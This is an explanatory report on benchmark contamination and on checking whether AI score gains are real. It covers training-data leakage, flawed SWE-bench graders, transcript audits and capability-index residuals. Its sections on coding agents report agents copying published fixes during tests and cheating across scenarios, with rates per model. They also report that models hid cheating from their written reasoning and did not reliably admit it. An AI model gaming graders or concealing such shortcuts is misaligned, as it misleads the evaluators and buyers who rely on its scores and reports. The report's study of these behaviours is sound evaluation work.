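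In a larger test, Bordt and colleagues added four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B, repeating each question four times. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. After ordinary training for 13% of the remaining steps, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about two points. OLMo-1B lost its gain faster, roughly in proportion to how much smaller it is.

One cause is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. The share of an update from step t₁ that remains at step t₂ is

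$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

where γ is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. If γ is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, each step preserves 99.997% of what was there, and after 100,000 steps about 5% is left. By this calculation, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end, and Llama 3 405B only the first 10%. The calculation is rough, because early updates also influence the direction of later ones, but in the experiments models forgot faster than it predicts.

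Forgetting reduces the effect of contamination on a score only if the exposure comes early and stops. Bordt and colleagues and Kocyigit and colleagues found that copies of test data spread evenly through training left the strongest effect, stronger even than copies concentrated near the end. In one German–English experiment with 100 copies, an early block of test data raised the score by about 70 BLEU points, and about 40 points of that gain remained some 100,000 steps later. Ordinary web leakage is more like the even spread, because developers usually shuffle their data. Forgetting also depends on the later training text being new. When Bordt and colleagues cycled through the same 100 million tokens instead, forgetting levelled off before the effect reached zero.

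Schaeffer and colleagues trained models on up to 16 times as much text without adding copies of the MATH test set. With more text, lightly contaminated models kept getting better at predicting the test solutions, while heavily contaminated ones got worse. The threshold between the two was 32 copies for the smallest model, ten for the next and one for the 93-million-parameter model.

### Fine-tuning can bring it back

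Most commercial models are trained further after pretraining. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested whether this later training revives forgotten test data. They first trained Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on another 25 billion tokens. For half of the models, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets. The contaminated models' scores jumped and then fell, and by the end were barely higher than those of the clean models.

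Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions on the benchmarks' official practice questions, either by fine-tuning on worked solutions or by reinforcement learning. The contaminated versions scored more than two points higher in all but one case, and at most four points higher. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so by Wang's rule such a lead has a standard error of up to 1.4 points, and each model had only one training run per condition. No single lead is convincing, but the same result across two model families and two subjects is stronger evidence. An audit of a base model could therefore miss contamination that raises the finished model's score.

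Fine-tuning seemed to do the opposite in the MATH experiments. It improved the loss on the test solutions for models with fewer than ten copies, left it unchanged at ten, and made it worse above that, perhaps because the models were overwriting memorised solutions. But Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model with itself before fine-tuning, while Kocyigit and Yildirim compared contaminated and clean models after fine-tuning. A contaminated model can forget part of what it memorised and still do better than a clean one. One study also spread the exposure through pretraining, while the other concentrated it in a later stage.

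After reinforcement learning, the contaminated models also scored slightly higher than the uncontaminated ones on GSMPlus and HumanEval, which Kocyigit and Yildirim had not planted in the training data. They take this as a sign of real skill. The HumanEval result is better evidence for that than the GSMPlus result, because GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions, and a model could do well on it partly because it had seen the originals.

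### Training on near-equivalent questions

Training data can also contain a reworded test question, or a different question with the same solution. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call these semantic duplicates. They searched for them in all the post-training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and in a 1% sample of its pretraining data.

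The researchers first converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and picked out the training items closest to each test question. A language model then judged whether learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test question. They found at least one near-equivalent for every question in MBPP, which asks for short Python functions such as one that flattens a nested list. They also found one for 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems.

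The CodeForces figure is less reliable than it looks because the judge checked 100 close matches per question in each of five datasets, and one false match is enough to count a question as having a duplicate. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated items, a set of 100 would produce at least one false match 63% of the time. In a check against human labels, the first judge accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates, though a stronger model then reviewed its choices. The figure is 28% if only the single closest match is counted. The MBPP result is more reliable because about 40% of the close matches were near-equivalents. Standard filters miss nearly all of the matching pairs in both benchmarks. The best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, and none removed even 0.3% of the MBPP pairs.

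To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or near-equivalents of one half. MuSR tests reasoning about stories and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles. The "seen" questions are those whose copies or near-equivalents were in the fine-tuning data, and the last column divides the gain on unseen questions by the gain on seen ones. Scores are in per cent:

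| Benchmark | Trained on | Before | After, seen | After, unseen | Gain retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 0.97 |
| MuSR | Near-equivalents | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 1.02 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 0.57 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded puzzles | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | – |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 0.14 |
| MBPP | Near-equivalents | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 0.83 |

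Training on exact copies of half the MBPP questions raised scores on that half but had almost no effect on the other. Near-equivalents raised both halves by similar amounts, although with only 210 questions per half, the measured ratio of 0.83 between the gains could easily be 0.5 or 1.2. On MuSR, even exact copies helped unseen questions as much as seen ones, so the model can't simply have been recalling answers. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data already contained about half of that test word for word. Its developers have since fixed the error.

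Spiesberger and colleagues then tested an amount of contamination they consider realistic, with four near-equivalents of each seen MuSR question among 10,000 fine-tuning examples. After ten passes through the data, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR questions than models fine-tuned without the near-equivalents. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the uncontaminated model got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The researchers estimated the amount from MBPP, and it is realistic for a single question in that benchmark, but they found no natural near-equivalents of MuSR questions. Including four for each of 125 questions also meant that near-equivalents made up 5% of the fine-tuning data.

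### Inflation or learning?

Spiesberger and colleagues call these gains shallow. MuSR is meant to measure reasoning in general, but a model that gained more than 20 points on it did no better on True Detective, another set of mysteries. Anyone who took the MuSR gain as evidence of better reasoning would have been misled, and the usual filters would not have flagged the problem.

One could equally say that Olmo 3 learned to solve MuSR problems. It answered new ones correctly, which is what a fresh set is meant to test, and people also learn from exercises that resemble the exam. Some results support this reading. Training on near-equivalents of MBPP problems raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, while training on exact copies did not raise it. True Detective is also a poor control. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it and guessing gives about 24%, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not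 have shown. The practice answers came from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and better teacher models produced larger gains. This suggests that Olmo 3 was learning how to reason through such stories as well as what they looked like.

Training on general material that only resembled the test questions barely raised any score, so the gains depended on practising the benchmark's own kind of problem. These gains are mostly learning, and an evaluator doesn't need to discount them when predicting performance on new questions of that kind. The score is inflated when used to predict performance on different work.

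### Why small-model results carry over only in part

How much a given number of test copies raises a score depends on how much other text is in the training data. In the MATH experiments, accuracy rose sharply when the test made up about 2% of the largest model's training data. Llama 3 70B was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, so 100 copies of MATH would have been about 0.001% of its data, and reaching 2% would have taken more than 200,000 copies. But larger models also memorise more from each copy. *The Contamination Paradox* attributes the conflicting results to the share of test tokens in the training data and the model's capacity to memorise them. As models grow, these two factors have opposite effects on the score, and results from a 344-million-parameter model can't show how they balance at frontier scale.

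Small models also have more to gain from memorising answers, because they can solve so few of the questions unaided. But larger models can benefit from forms of contamination that small ones can't. Rewording removed the whole advantage in the MATH experiments, but Bordt and colleagues cite earlier work in which a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gained over 20 points from training on reworded test questions.

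The effect of timing is also uncertain for commercial models. Bordt and colleagues did not study training after pretraining, and Kocyigit and Yildirim's fine-tuning was brief compared with the reinforcement learning that many current models receive. An outside evaluator who finds contamination usually doesn't know how often the test appeared in the training data, at what stage, or whether the answers were included, though the developer can look this up. Without those details, the same finding could mean that the score is inflated by 20 points or not at all.

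## Checking how coding agents earned their passes

Outside evaluators can seldom see what a model trained on, but the transcript of a coding agent's run shows what the agent read, wrote and ran on the way to its answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that reporting only a pass or fail discards this evidence. One agent can pass a task by fixing the bug and another by copying somebody else's fix, and the agent that copied may well fail a new task of the same kind. An agent can also fail because a tool was missing or a test was wrong. All of this has happened on SWE-bench and its successors, which several teams have audited.

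### Tests that reward a good memory

SWE-bench grades an agent's fix with the software project's own tests, which the agent can't see. The project's developers wrote some of these tests to check the fix they adopted, so a different fix that works just as well can fail them.

To exclude unfair tests from SWE-bench Verified, which it created in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. In the six months to February 2026, the top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required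 particular details of the code, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description didn't mention.

Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5 to 10%, and OpenAI did not audit 362 other tasks. If no fair solution could pass those 82, an agent could honestly score at most 83.6%.

In one flawed task, the hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the task description. An agent can write a correct solution and still fail because it gave the function another name, whereas having memorized the published fix would let it use the name the tests require.

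OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2 benefited from this kind of knowledge. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a new parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for, and in its reasoning the model placed that parameter in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. A programmer working on the original issue could not have looked this up, because those versions did not exist yet. The model would likewise lack such information when working on a newly reported issue.

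The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the record score rose in six months. This doesn't prove that memorization caused the rise, since earlier models may have memorized some fixes too.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three chat models about every task, over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of published fixes. In one case, Gemini gave the exact change when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 could see the fixes and could have revealed them, so OpenAI checked the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model remembered, so the results can't be used to tell which model's score is more inflated. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

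### Wrong patches that pass

Because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed, its audit was good at finding tests that are too strict and bad at finding tests that are too lenient. Finding lenient tests requires checking the passes. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier findings that 12.75% of one early agent's patches (the code changes it submitted) were wrong but passed, and that 7.8% of the passing patches in a study of three systems were wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench Verified and found 169 wrong patches that had passed. Regrading changed 11 of the 45 places on the leaderboard.

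In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated plausible but wrong patches and used them to find what the existing tests missed. Their stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the top 30 agents' patches that had previously passed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Its lead over the four agents that overtook it was therefore an artefact of the weak tests. But new tests can be too strict, so some of the rejected patches may have been correct.

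*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, found that project maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would, so the result understates what they could do with some help. It still suggests that a pass on SWE-bench Verified is weaker evidence of mergeable code than it seems.

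### SWE-Bench Pro and copied fixes

SWE-Bench Pro came out in 2025 with longer tasks from public and private code. The private tasks are somewhat protected because their fixes aren't on the web. The public split has 731 tasks from 11 projects, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI investigators, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of those broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks are broken, which could be too low because nobody checked the other 445 as closely. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of the whole set, which found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable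 as written, a narrower category that leaves out tasks with lenient tests.

An agent with internet access can also look up answers during the test, including fixes that its model never saw in training. Even newly collected issues are therefore exposed once somebody publishes the fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions.

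In 2025, such copying seemed rare. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its transcripts of agents attempting 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks with internet access. Of the five models it names, only o3 had passed any tasks by reading a newer version of the code, and it did so on two.

The numbers were much larger by October 2026, when Dan, Da and colleagues published a revised version of the public split in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). They had found that one frontier model copied the published solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, which hosts the projects, the model still passed 237 of those tasks.

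The model could therefore solve about two thirds of the copied tasks without the published answer. Marking all 351 as failures would have lowered its score by 48 points, but when access was blocked, failures on these tasks lowered it by only about 16. The same problem arose with recited questions, where giving no credit penalized ERNIE too heavily. Rerunning the tasks gives a much better estimate than counting them all as failures.

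Dan and colleagues also give results from another revision, SWE-Bench Pro Verified. With leaked solutions blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. An agent's result on a task can vary from run to run, but chance alone would produce about as many changes in each direction. The 15 therefore give a rough estimate of the noise, and about 170 of the 186 lost passes probably depended on the leaks.

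What copying does to a gain depends on which model copies more. For the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, ran models with ordinary access and again with published fixes blocked. In percentage points, the leads changed like this:

| Comparison | Benchmark | Lead with access | Lead without | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 over Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 14.8 | 6.0 | 0.40 |
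| Claude Opus 4.8 over Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 12.0 | 10.4 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 over Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 12.4 | 19.0 | 1.53 |

Opus 4.6 lost less than a point when it couldn't look up fixes, so most of its successor's gain on SWE-bench Multilingual seems to have come from looking them up. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 also lost 14.1 points, but Composer 2.5 lost 20.7, so copying had hidden part of Opus 4.8's lead over Composer. This result is more credible because Composer is Cursor's own model.

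Jain used an AI auditor to check Opus 4.8's transcripts from SWE-Bench Pro, and it classified 63% of the passes as using a retrieved fix. Those passes make up about 55% of all tasks, roughly four times the 14.1 points the model lost, so here too the model could have solved most of the copied tasks by itself.

Blocking the internet also removes legitimate help such as documentation, which weakens these comparisons. Jain's prompts also affected the results, since agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when told to keep working without stopping. Neither setup removes fixes that a model remembers from training, so the share of a lead that holds on fresh tasks could be smaller than the table suggests.

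### Repaired tasks and higher scores

To make V2, Dan and colleagues audited all 731 tasks with AI agents, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the flags and repairs. When they rewrote a task description in response to a flag, a second engineer who had not seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which makes 480 out of 731, and left 642 in the benchmark. Counting each task once under its main defect, they found:

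| Defect | Tasks | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| The grading setup or environment decides the result | 247 | Too low |
| The tests require something the description doesn't state | 141 | Too low |
| The tests miss part of the change | 34 | Too high |
| The description gives away part of the answer | 22 | Too high |
| The description contradicts the tests | 15 | Too low |
| Other | 21 | – |

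Defects that make correct solutions fail outnumber the others by 403 to 56. But not all 480 tasks were broken. Most of the repairs in the first row only narrowed which tests the grader runs, and 15 tasks in the last row received edits that fixed no defect, so the total is compatible with OpenAI's estimate of 30%.

In one of these tasks, the agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. Two agent setups followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". After Dan and colleagues added the missing rule to the description, every system they tried solved the task. They examined 27 tasks with repaired descriptions. Under the old descriptions, 18 of these had been failed by every agent setup, and the frontier systems now all solve 15. The researchers also fixed a grader fault that had spoiled 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3.

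Other benchmarks have had graders that were too strict. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and studies in which errors with tools accounted for more than half of agents' failed tasks.

On V2, with no internet access, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks and fails only four. Claude Fable 5.1 solves 99.1%. These scores show how much the old graders understated the models' skill, but not that the models would do as well on fresh tasks. Dan and colleagues point out that the projects and their fixes are older than the models, so a model may still remember some of them. They also used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to find tasks that reject reasonable solutions. This may give those two models a small advantage, because unfair failures that affected only other models were more likely to go unnoticed.

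V2 also leaves the top models almost no room to improve. GPT-6 Astra beats the older GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.4 points, 96.9% to 95.5%. Dan and colleagues provide a harder subset of 51 tasks, where Astra leads by 7.8 points, but that is only four tasks. By Wang's rule, neither lead reaches two standard errors. The two models also ran at different effort levels.

### How grader errors change a gap

Suppose a model truly solves a share t of the tasks. The grader accepts a share a of its wrong solutions (the false-pass rate) and rejects a share b of its correct ones (the false-fail rate). Its score is then

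$$\text{score} = t(1-b) + (1-t)\,a = a + (1-a-b)\,t$$

If the two rates are the same for both models, subtracting one score from the other gives

$$\text{measured gap} = (1-a-b)\times\text{true gap}$$

Both kinds of error shrink the measured gap. Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, audited the original SWE-Bench Pro and reports 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. At those rates, the measured gap is 0.67 times the true gap, so a true gap of ten points would show up as 6.7. If an evaluator then used a flawless grader on the fresh set, gain retention would be about 1.5 solely because the grader changed.

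The rates may differ between models, however. A model that remembers the published fixes satisfies unstated requirements more often, which lowers its false-fail rate. Here are four invented cases, in per cent, which use Datacurve's rates unless the first column gives another:

| What differs | Older model, true → score | Newer model, true → score | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only skill | 60 → 48.2 | 70 → 54.9 | 10 | 6.7 |
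| Newer model remembers fixes (false-fail rate 10%) | 70 → 54.9 | 70 → 65.4 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Newer model gets more wrong patches past weak tests (false-pass rate 20%) | 70 → 54.9 | 70 → 58.5 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Skill, and older model remembers fixes (false-fail rate 10%) | 60 → 57.2 | 70 → 54.9 | 10 | −2.3 |

In the second case, two equally skilled models score ten points apart, and the whole gain would disappear on fresh tasks. In the last case, a real ten-point improvement looks like a small decline.

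Datacurve's rates can't apply to every model. If the grader rejected a quarter of all correct solutions, even a perfect programmer would score only 75%, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% with ordinary access. Looking up or remembering the fixes would explain some of the difference. The audit may also have overestimated the error rates. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, it used 30 random tasks and an AI judge, and Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark. VentureBeat gives the rates as 8.5% and 24%, but it isn't entirely clear from the two accounts whether these are shares of wrong and correct solutions, as the formula requires, or shares of all runs.

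An evaluator can avoid this problem by having engineers check a sample of each model's passes and failures. If they find that a share u of the passes are wrong and a share v of the failures are actually correct, then

$$t = \text{score}\times(1-u) + (1-\text{score})\times v$$

Suppose the newer model scores 80% and the older one 70%. Engineers reject 10% of the newer model's passes and 5% of the older one's, and judge 30% of each model's failures unfair. The corrected scores are 78% and 75.5%, so the gain shrinks from ten points to 2.5. If the engineers check 100 passes and 100 failures per model, sampling alone gives the corrected gain a standard error of more than three points, so confirming a small gain requires a larger sample.

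### Cheating rates and leaderboard rules

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating here includes taking a shortcut that fools the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, or overstepping the task's limits. These are some of the rates from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report:

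| Model | Runs with cheating, % |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

Subtracting these rates from a benchmark score would be a mistake. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most of Gray Swan's runs, yet it solved 94.9% of the V2 tasks when Dan and colleagues blocked the internet and graded its patches in a clean copy of the environment. A high rate is a reason to read that model's transcripts first and to distrust scores from an open environment. A gain between two models also needs extra care when their rates are very different.

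Newer models do not necessarily cheat more. Jain found a steep rise in cheating from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 but no such rise among OpenAI's models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found no clear trend with capability, although every model it tested tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks. AISI suggests that the details of a model's training matter more.

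Some leaderboards now enforce rules about how agents pass. Terminal-Bench 2.0 requires a transcript of every passing attempt, and an AI judge examines each one. If an agent exploited a loophole, for example by finding the solution online, that attempt scores zero. If the people who submitted the agent altered the benchmark or supplied answers, the organisers remove the whole entry. They adopted these rules after several such cases, including one in which a team had changed the time limits and said it did not know this was forbidden. Scoring exploited attempts as zero is a sensible deterrent, but the 237 passes that remained when GitHub was blocked show that it can underestimate an agent's skill.

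### A checklist for reading transcripts

This checklist draws mainly on CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* and on *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and other groups.

- Check that both models had the same internet access, project files, limits and rules. CAISI discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without.
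- Look for faults in the environment before judging the agent. Search for missing tools, repeated error messages, refusals and runs that hit a limit.
- Read the tasks that only one of the two models passed, because the gain is the difference between these two groups. If the newer model alone passed 60 tasks and the older one alone passed 35, an evaluator can read all 95.
- Add a random sample of other passes. If 60 random passes contain no copied fix, the true share is probably below 5%.
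- Include suspicious cases, such as very short successes, tasks with different results on repeated attempts, and hard tasks solved by an agent that failed easier ones.
- Keep the task description, the hidden tests, the published fix and the result at hand. CAISI's AI reviewers became much more reliable once they had the intended solutions.
- For each pass, ask whether the agent opened a published answer, used a name or rule that it had not been given, or wrote code that works only for the tested cases.
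- For each failure, ask whether the patch satisfies a reasonable reading of the description. If it does, count a grader error.
- Use AI reviewers to search the full set of transcripts, and start with broad criteria that flag too much. Combine several reviewers, have people confirm what they flag, and test them on known cases to see how much they miss.
- Don't rely on the agent's own account. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and did not reliably admit it when asked.
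- Rerun passes that relied on a published answer with access blocked, and grade the new patches in a clean copy of the environment. Rerun some ordinary passes in the same way to measure the noise.
- Report how many passes became failures and how many failures became passes, separately for each model, and publish the transcripts if possible.

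## Checking whether the gain appears on other tests

A newer model that is better at programming should do better on most programming tests, not just the one in its launch announcement. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. So if a model jumps ahead on one coding benchmark but not on similar ones, the evaluator should look for what is different about that benchmark. Evaluators can do this check with published scores, without new questions or transcripts.

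The correlations overstate how similar benchmarks are for most purposes. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between any two tests. Buyers usually compare models released within a few months of each other, and benchmark scores will be less correlated among those models.

### Fitting a common capability score

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that each model m has a single capability C, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

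$$\text{predicted score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability.

Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They chose all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The scale is arbitrary, so they set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The public index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). *Messier* (2026) fitted the same kind of score to a separate collection of agent results and got a similar ranking, with a correlation of 0.84.

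A **residual** is a model's actual score minus its predicted score. Here is an invented example with three ordinary tests and one that the developer advertises. The newer model's scores on the three ordinary tests give it a capability of 2.2.

| Test | Difficulty | Slope | Predicted, % | Actual, % | Residual, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 2 | 69 | 70 | +1 |
| B | 2.2 | 2 | 50 | 49 | −1 |
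| C | 2.0 | 1.5 | 57 | 58 | +1 |
| Advertised test | 2.0 | 3 | 65 | 80 | +15 |

The fit should leave out the advertised test. Including all four scores would raise the estimated capability to 2.3 and the predicted score to 71%, which would shrink the residual to nine points.

To judge a gain, the evaluator needs the older model's residual too:

$$\text{unexplained gain} = \text{residual}_{\text{newer}} - \text{residual}_{\text{older}}$$

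Suppose the older model has a capability of 2.0, which predicts a score of 50% on the advertised test, and it scored 52%. The reported gain is 28 points. The rise in capability accounts for about 15 of those points and leaves 13 unexplained.

### Ordinary residuals are large

A difference of 13 points may not be unusual. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.81, which means the predictions explain 81% of the variation in scores. The standard deviation of the residuals is therefore √0.19, or about 0.44, times that of the scores. If models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, a typical residual is about 9 points, and two unrelated residuals typically differ by about 12. Most gains in launch announcements are smaller than that, so this check can detect only severe inflation.

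Some residuals come from the harness. Epoch AI's data include outside results from different setups, and the index uses each model's best score on each benchmark. If a developer found a better harness for one test, the model's score on that test would have a positive residual.

Other unexpectedly high scores come from real specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns in the score differences that a single general capability doesn't explain. In the clearest pattern, models did well on agent tasks but badly on vision and advanced mathematics, and the five models that showed it most were all Claude models. The pattern was only borderline significant, but it fits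 Anthropic's focus on coding agents. An evaluator should therefore first check whether a coding gain also appears on other coding tests. If the model beats its predicted scores on all of them, specialisation is the more likely explanation.

A small residual doesn't rule out inflated scores either. If the developer trained on several related benchmarks, the inflated scores raise the capability estimate, so each score looks normal. The check works best when only one test is affected. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) simulated that case by adding 10 or 20% of the score range to some models' results on one benchmark, which made that benchmark harder to predict from the others.

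Nobody seems to have tested whether gains with large residuals shrink more on fresh questions. The closest evidence, from experiments that gave every model the same practice before the test, suggests that fresh questions would not remove the cause of many residuals.

### Practising the task without seeing the test

A developer can prepare a model for multiple-choice exams without showing it any of the exam questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It includes adding question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining data and choosing the data mix by how much it improves benchmark scores. They regard the practice as legitimate, or at least unavoidable.

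They tested 56 base models and compared those trained before November 2023 with later ones, using the regression

$$A = \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here A is accuracy, C is now the computation spent on pretraining, c_e is the point below which models only guess, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computation, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

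Then they fine-tuned every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose advantage became small and statistically insignificant. Models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking.

Memorised questions could have produced the newer models' advantage on MMLU, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of questions while keeping their content. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally test which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no clear advantage on these benchmarks, but a large one appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's style, with lettered options. When they removed the lettered options from MMLU, the advantage there disappeared. The newer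 models had mostly become better at multiple-choice exams, which matters little to users who don't ask lettered questions.

The GSM8K gap may have been a real difference in skill, even though it closed after fine-tuning. Working through 600,000 maths problems teaches mathematics as well as a format. If the newer models had learned to solve such problems during pretraining and the older ones learned it from the fine-tuning, the gap would close. A buyer who will use the model as sold should count that difference. Equal fine-tuning instead shows which model is the better starting point for further training.

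In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the experiment to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. When they fine-tuned each model on each benchmark's practice questions before testing it, the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that the share of model pairs in the same order on both benchmarks rose from 76% to 88%. After the fine-tuning, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Unequal practice may therefore explain much of what a common capability score fails to predict. But the models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to frontier models.

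This also limits how well a residual can predict results on fresh data. Practice in a benchmark's format helps with new questions in that format, so a gain can have a large residual and still have a retention near 1.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to give models equal practice without a training set. They trained each model with reinforcement learning, first on one solved example and then on the benchmark's questions, where they rewarded the answer the model gave most often. Before this training, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning led the base model by 27 points on average. After it, the lead almost vanished, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, stayed ahead.

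Qwen2.5-Math is an awkward choice for this experiment because it can recite much of MATH-500. Training on those questions may have helped the base model retrieve memorised answers. Wang and Heckel got nearly the same results when they trained on half of MATH-500 and tested on the other half, but the model has probably memorised questions from both halves. They also found that Llama models behaved similarly, which is more reassuring.

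### Comparing public tests with unpublished ones

Most outsiders cannot fine-tune closed models equally, but they can compare results on a public benchmark with results on a test of similar work that no developer has seen. CAISI (2026) did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but it was about eight months behind the American frontier on a set that CAISI had chosen in advance.

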